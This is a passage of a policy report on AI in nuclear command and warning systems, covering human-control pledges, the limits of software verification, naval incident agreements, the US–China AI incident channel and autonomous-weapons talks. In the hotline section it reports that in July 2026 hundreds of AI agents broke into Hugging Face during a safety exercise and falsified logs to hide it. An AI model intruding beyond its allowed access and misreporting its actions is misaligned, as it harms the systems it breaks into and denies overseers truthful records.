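| US–China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Two nuclear-armed states |
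| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems, including those with AI | 118 states; six nuclear-armed states voted against |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | India |
| Appeal by parties to the nuclear ban treaty, December 2026 | All nuclear weapons | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons |

The word "informing" in the 2022 texts could cover a warning, but a government can interpret it loosely. An officer who approves the software's report with one click has arguably controlled the action that informed the President. Daryl Kimball's remarks, published by the Arms Control Association as *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quote the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". That statement does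 not break the American pledge. Kimball adds that speed may weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. A President might choose freely among options that a program had narrowed down months earlier.

The General Assembly resolution goes furthest because it demands human control and oversight of the whole command system. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it despite their own 2022 pledge. Russia, Israel and North Korea also voted against it. A vote against the resolution is weak evidence that a government wants automated launch, because some governments may have objected to its breadth or to its reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons.

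American support for general texts on military AI has weakened too. In 2024, 165 states voted for a draft on the subject in the Assembly's disarmament committee and only Russia and North Korea voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against a follow-up text in the Assembly.

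The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, asks states to train personnel to guard against automation bias and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. An early version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the final version left this out.

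These texts still have some use, because a general who proposes automated launch would have to explain why his government should break a public promise. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. For instance, two states could promise that no single program will combine all their warning data, or that an officer will always see the radar readings separately.

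### Why software is hard to verify

A rival would then want to know whether the other side had kept such a promise. Under the American–Russian treaty that expired in 2026, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on a missile. Inspectors could not check software this way, because a program that waits for a person's approval may differ from one that does not by a single setting, which would not appear in satellite photographs.

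An inspector could take a digital fingerprint of an approved program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the program, and check it again later. A match would show that the computer held the approved version on the day of the visit, but the owner could replace it afterwards or keep another version on a computer the inspector never saw. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow a full examination of its warning software, because an inspector who learned how it worked might also learn how to deceive it.

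Even a perfect inspection of the software would miss much of what determines whether humans have real control. Two warning centres could run identical programs, yet one might give its officers five minutes to decide and a separate radar display, while the other gives them twenty seconds and a button. States could show each other partial evidence of these conditions by inviting observers to exercises or describing their procedures. But a state might stage an exercise to mislead observers, and a description that reassures a rival may also help it plan an attack.

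Suspicion makes it even harder for rivals to agree on such measures. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to export controls.

Even without inspection, a government may keep a promise of human control over launch decisions if the promise suits it, as the 2024 pledge probably suits the United States and China. Such promises are least reliable from the weaker states that may be most tempted to automate a launch, and those states are also the least likely to admit inspectors.

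### Rules of behaviour

States can avoid some of the verification problem by regulating what machines do instead of what software they contain. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union regulated the behaviour of warships after years of dangerous manoeuvres. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review complaints.

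A captain could see a violation from the bridge, so neither navy had to inspect the other's equipment. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the annual meetings continued through the tense early 1980s. Better relations in the 1970s may explain part of the improvement. The agreement did not prevent every incident. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea.

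Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It might set a minimum distance between drones and foreign ships, forbid drones from simulating attacks, and hold owners responsible for what their drones do, even if no one ordered it. This would reduce the number of encounters that could start an automatic exchange and give each side a known rule for judging the other's behaviour.

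The naval agreement worked partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions that could kill their own sailors. A state that loses only a drone has less to fear, and one that uses drones to probe a rival's defences benefits from uncertainty about what they will do. A captain can also explain his actions by radio, whereas a small drone may not even carry a mark identifying its owner. Such an agreement would be most useful in peacetime, when both governments would prefer to treat an incident as an accident.

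### Hotlines and the US–China incident channel

To explain an accident to a rival, one government must call and the other must answer. India and Pakistan had a hotline when an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, yet India did not warn Pakistan in time. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026), by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues for making such communication routine before a crisis.

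In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the American term.

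The planned US-China channel is for AI systems that go wrong, and its likely triggers have little to do with missile warnings. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. If one side's software accidentally disabled a satellite ground station, a prompt explanation might keep the other side from treating the loss as the start of an attack. A real attacker could send the same explanation, so the message would need to include evidence.

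The sender also has to know that something has gone wrong. Triolo pointed out that both governments would first need to require companies to report serious incidents. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. By OpenAI's account, the attack ended on 13 July and the company learned only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, a delay that would be too long for a nuclear warning centre.

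In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments accept those words, the pledge now extends beyond nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese account, in which Xi calls for AI to remain under human control. Neither account defines a major operation, and an automatic exchange between drones could begin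 well below that level.

Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' "No winners in nuclear war" notes that they set no deadline or format for it.

### The autumn talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on conventional autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026.

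Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough, but a treaty without the main military powers would not slow an exchange between them.

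Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of the debate is about protecting civilians and deciding who is accountable. Rules that kept a person in the loop for each attack would also slow a flash war. They would not restrict software that finds a target and recommends it to an officer, because a person still makes the final choice.

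Two weeks later the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all nuclear arsenals. Unlike most such declarations, theirs warned about AI in early warning as well as in command. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### What restraint would give up

Some opponents of automation would go further than any of these texts and keep AI out of nuclear warning altogether. That would give up improvements such as the automatic comparisons that might have ended the alarms of 1980 and 1995 sooner. Software could also remove some false alarms at the start, so that tired officers would not have to catch them.

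How much better software helps depends on what officers do after it is introduced. Suppose the present system gives one false alarm in every 1,000 crisis days, officers catch 90 per cent of false alarms, and better software cuts the rate to one in every 10,000 days.

| Software | False alarms per 1,000 crisis days | Share that officers catch | False alarms that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
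| Better, officers as alert as before | 0.1 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Better, officers trust it too much | 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 |

In the second row, a government that refused the software out of caution would accept ten times as many dangerous false alarms. In the third row, it would give up almost nothing. The invented figures leave out missed attacks, which better software might also reduce, and forged signals, which the software might make more dangerous.

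Defenders of AI have a good case against a complete ban. The case is strongest for simple programs that compare sensor readings and report disagreements, and weaker for programs that replace those readings with their own conclusions. A government could adopt the first kind and test it alongside the existing system for several years, showing officers its output only after they had recorded their own judgments. It would then learn how often the software was right and whether officers still caught its mistakes.
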